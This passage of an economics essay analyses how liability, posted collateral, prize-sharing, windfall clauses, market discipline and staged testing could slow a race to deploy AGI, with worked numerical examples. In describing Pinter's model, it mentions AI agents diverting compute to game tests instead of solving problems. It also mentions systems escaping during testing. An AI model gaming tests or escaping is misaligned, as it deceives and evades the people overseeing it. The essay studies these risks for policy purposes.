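Tan accepts that liability works best for disasters that society survives, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He argues that liability would still reduce the risk of extinction, because the same flaws could cause both kinds of disaster and a developer can't tell in advance which one to expect. This is plausible for flaws that make a system generally unreliable. But a company could also fix the failures it expects to pay for and neglect a rarer one that would cause extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

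### Collateral posted in advance

Tan proposes collateral as an answer to these problems. Before deploying, an actor would have to put money into an account with an independent custodian, or into a catastrophe bond held by a separate legal entity. The actor would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. The penalty would therefore fall due while institutions still existed to enforce it.

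His formula describes a different policy. It multiplies the collateral by the chance of failure, as if the actor lost the money only in a catastrophe. If an uncertified deployer is certain to lose it, the amount that brings racing rivals to the planner's threshold is not 200 but:

2(1 − π)D = 2 × 0.2 × 100 = 40

This makes collateral much more practical than Tan suggests, though at D = 1,000 the amount would still be 400, forty times the investment. The regulator would also have to estimate the risk to set the amount. If the chance of failure were 50 percent instead of 20, the collateral would have to be 100, but a liability of 200 on failure would still be correct.

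Collateral of 40 isn't enough to force an actor to get a certificate. At V = 100, going first is worth 70 more than going second, so an actor would rather lose the 40 than let its rival win. Tan concedes that an actor could find total dominance worth the forfeit. Collateral rules out uncertified deployment altogether only if it exceeds πV − I, which grows with the prize.

The standard for the certificate matters just as much, because a certified deployer gets its money back and has no further reason to wait. At V = 25, the planner would approve a system only if the chance of ruin was below 6.7 percent, or below 0.7 percent if D were 1,000. With a weaker standard, the rivals would race to get the certificate.

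Posting money in advance ensures that the deployer can pay, up to the amount posted. But an actor can't post more than it has, and Tan admits that 2D would exceed the resources of any company or government if D were global ruin. The deposit also needs a custodian that the deployer can't overrule. This is feasible when the deployer is a company, but the players in Tan's model are sovereign states, and a government that gained decisive power over every other country could probably take its deposit back.

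### Giving the loser a share

Prize-sharing reduces the reward for being first and makes it less costly to be second. If the follower receives a share S of the prize, the thresholds are:

| Follower's share | Preemption threshold | Leader's break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 45% | 125 | 68.2 |
| 50% | none | 75 |

The suicide region disappears at 40 percent, but not with a liability of 2D. At 40 percent, the leader and the follower both expect a payoff of zero when V is 62.5, so an actor has the same threshold whether or not it fears an imminent rival.

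If the follower's share is larger, each rival may want the other to go first. At 45 percent and V = 100, deploying is worth 14 to the leader but 16 to the follower, who doesn't pay the investment cost. Tan regards a higher share as a useful safety margin, since delay does less harm than ruin. But the margin isn't guaranteed, because an actor that gave up waiting for its rival would still profit from deploying. If the rivals split the investment cost as well as the prize, each would expect 0.4V − 25 whoever deployed, and both would want to go ahead only if V were above 62.5.

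The right share depends on the size of the catastrophe. With D at 1,000, a 40 percent share still gives a preemption threshold of 62.5, but the planner's threshold is 512.5. Matching the planner's threshold would take a share of 48.8 percent, and a small error in the share would change the result greatly, since 48 percent gives a threshold of 312.5 and 49 percent gives 625.

Sharing the prize also doesn't make the rivals care about outsiders. Even if they cooperated perfectly, they would still deploy at 62.5, however many other people a failure would harm. A large enough liability could correct for that. Tan recommends using both for a different reason: liability makes an unsafe deployment more costly, and prize-sharing makes deploying first less urgent. In the worked case, a 20 percent share and a liability of 100 would together lead racing rivals to deploy at 62.5.

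### Would the winner honour the deal?

Tan's example of prize-sharing is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). Under the clause, an AI company would promise to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. It would make the promise before any company had a serious prospect of earning such profits, when giving them up would still seem to cost little.

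But the donations would go to humanity broadly, not to the company that came second, so they would reduce the winner's reward without giving the loser much reason to accept defeat. If the follower received none of the money, donating 40 percent of the prize would raise the preemption threshold only to 20.8. The winner would have to donate 80 percent to raise it to 62.5. At that rate, an actor with no imminent rival would need a prize of 187.5 to break even, so the clause would also discourage worthwhile deployment.

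Companies may be willing to sign a windfall clause. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to a model of competition between AI developers. They found that firms benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. In the model, firms rarely want to withdraw even after learning how capable their rivals are. However, they learn this before anyone has won, and the temptation to break the promise is greatest once the profits arrive.

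The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made this objection in a 2020 critique, later posted online as *jan leike on the windfall clause*. A company that owed most of an $11 trillion annual profit could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. Large internet companies already work hard to avoid taxes on far smaller sums.

Before deploying, rivals would consider the chance that the winner escapes its obligation to share. If each puts that chance at 50 percent, a promised share of 40 percent is worth only 20 percent, and the preemption threshold falls from 62.5 to 20.8. A named rival with a large claim would at least have more reason to sue than billions of people each owed a little. Rivals could also exchange shares in each other's companies before anyone wins, so that the loser would already own part of the winning company.

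Prize-sharing is much harder to make credible between states, because a winner with the dominance that Tan expects could ignore any treaty requiring it to share. Prize-sharing is therefore more credible when AGI would bring enormous profits but leave courts and governments able to enforce a contract.

### Why shareholders may not price a common loss

If a reckless company's share price fell, its investors might make it slow down without any new law. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, gives two reasons why this may not happen. In its model, companies invest in AI agents that divert some of their computing capacity to tasks their owners don't want, such as getting a high score on a test without solving the problem. As the total capacity diverted by all agents rises, so does the chance of a disaster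 that destroys part of the economy's output.

Each investor is too small to affect the probability of this disaster on its own, so it treats the probability as fixed. It considers its own possible losses but ignores how its investment adds to everyone's risk. In one numerical example, companies install 1 unit of AI capacity, while about 0.86 would be best for society.

The other reason concerns the price of a share. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that halves everyone's income, including company dividends. Each dollar would then matter twice as much to people who were half as rich, at least with the utility function Pinter uses, where γ is 1. Relative to a dollar in normal times, a share is worth:

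0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 1

The result is still 1 if the disaster destroys 90 percent of income, because dividends fall to a tenth of what they were and each dollar matters ten times as much. If output and current consumption are held fixed, neither the probability nor the size of the common loss affects the share price.

This resembles Tan's cancellation effect but has a different cause, and it depends more on people's preferences. The same calculation would give about 0.94 if γ were 0.5 and 1.2 if γ were 2, so in the second case a greater risk of disaster would make the share more valuable. None of these cases covers extinction, since nobody would be left to receive a dividend or collect on a bet against the company.

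In Pinter's analysis, markets still provide some discipline. When agents divert more capacity, companies need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. An agent that cares partly about profit then has a reason to do more useful work. The common risk weakens this incentive because a disaster would reduce profits but not the agent's test score.

Whether restricting investment helps also depends on the details. In a two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity improves welfare in one industry and reduces it in the other. The assumption that every investor is tiny also doesn't fit the largest laboratories well, since each may account for a substantial part of the danger. But even their shareholders would bear only a fraction of the harm. Investors can avoid a liability that falls on one company by buying shares in a safer competitor, but they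 can't avoid a common loss this way.

### How much of the harm should a company bear?

A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused might be too cautious, because it doesn't receive all the benefits. Choi and colleagues derive a rule that takes this into account. The harm that a company doesn't pay for, divided by its liability, should equal the benefit to consumers divided by the company's profit.

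Suppose a safe system earns the company 100 and gives consumers 300 in benefits, while an unsafe one causes 1,000 in harm. The company receives a quarter of the benefits, so it should bear a quarter of the harm, or 250. If it had to decide immediately, it would then deploy if the chance that the system is unsafe were below 29 percent, which is also the limit for society. If it bore the full 1,000, its limit would be 9 percent.

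Tan's double liability rule leaves out the benefits of a safe AGI to outsiders. In the worked case, if outsiders gained as much from a safe AGI as the winner did and lost nothing in a catastrophe, the planner's threshold would be 31.25 instead of 62.5. A liability of 75 would be enough to bring racing rivals to that threshold.

Choi and colleagues' rule gives a single company the right incentives, but it doesn't stop two companies from racing. So they also suggest reducing the first mover's advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Giving universities more computing power and data could make AI systems less alike, which would weaken another cause of racing in their model. Open-weight models would also give more people access to the technology, a danger that their economic model of two companies can't capture.

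Higher liability could stop some of these races. In case A from the section on private losses, where a firm lost 100 if its system was unsafe, both firms deployed early although both would have done better by waiting. Under the formulas of Choi and colleagues, if the loss rose to 103, each firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait. At 123, each would wait even if it expected its rival to deploy. The higher liability has no drawback in case A, because the firms have a perfect test and will deploy only safe systems later. With a weaker test, it could also discourage firms from deploying useful systems.

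### When developers think the risk is small

Liability works less well if developers are more optimistic than the regulator, because they expect to pay less. The table shows the preemption threshold when both rivals underestimate a risk that the regulator puts at 20 percent:

| Rivals' estimate of the risk | Liability of 200 on failure | Certain charge of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 52.6 |
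| 1% | 12.1 | 50.5 |

A liability of 200 makes almost no difference to rivals that put the risk at 1 percent. The certain charge keeps most of its effect because the regulator sets it using its own estimate of the risk. But to bring the threshold back to 62.5, the regulator would have to set higher charges for more optimistic developers, such as 49 for those who thought the risk was 5 percent. That would give developers a reason to overstate how risky they think the technology is.

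Guerreiro and colleagues show that when a developer's beliefs are private, this problem prevents ordinary taxes from producing the best outcome. Their two-stage policy, a limited test followed by approval or withdrawal, avoids the problem because the regulator controls the number of users directly. The regulator must enforce that limit but doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

The size of the test depends on how valuable the information is compared with the harm the test may do. In one version of the formula, a test with a quarter of the users needed to guarantee an answer has a 50 percent chance of providing one. A developer that thinks the ratio of benefit to harm is twice as high as the regulator does will want four times as many users in the test. Developers may therefore run tests voluntarily but make them too large.

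In the 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues recommended combining mandatory tests with liability. In the 2026 version, they find that tests and approval are enough without liability, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. Europe's AI Act, which includes bans and supervised testing, is closer to this policy than the American approach of relying mainly on lawsuits after harm occurs.

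A compulsory test can also restore the option value of waiting, because it bars rivals from deploying in the meantime. In the example with two rivals, a year of testing and V = 50, each expected to gain 14.5 if both waited. Requiring both to complete the test would secure that gain without either having to trust the other. The requirement would also work if losses were shared, since a perfect test would keep every unsafe system off the market.

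Guerreiro and colleagues, like Gans, assume that limited use does proportionally less harm, which may not be true of a system that could escape during the test. They also say that if a release can't be reversed, the regulator should simply approve systems with a positive expected benefit and forbid the rest. But they model irreversibility by giving the later period no weight, so waiting can't gain anything in that case. The actor in the year-of-testing example also faced an irreversible decision but did better by testing first.

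Their model treats the regulator's view of the risk as correct and has only one developer. A regulator that misjudged the risk would either withhold useful systems or approve dangerous ones. A national regulator also can't hold back a foreign rival. If the United States made its own companies wait while China did not, the American companies would lose the protection that made waiting worthwhile. Choi and colleagues therefore think avoiding a global race may require the two governments to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to manage the risks of nuclear weapons.
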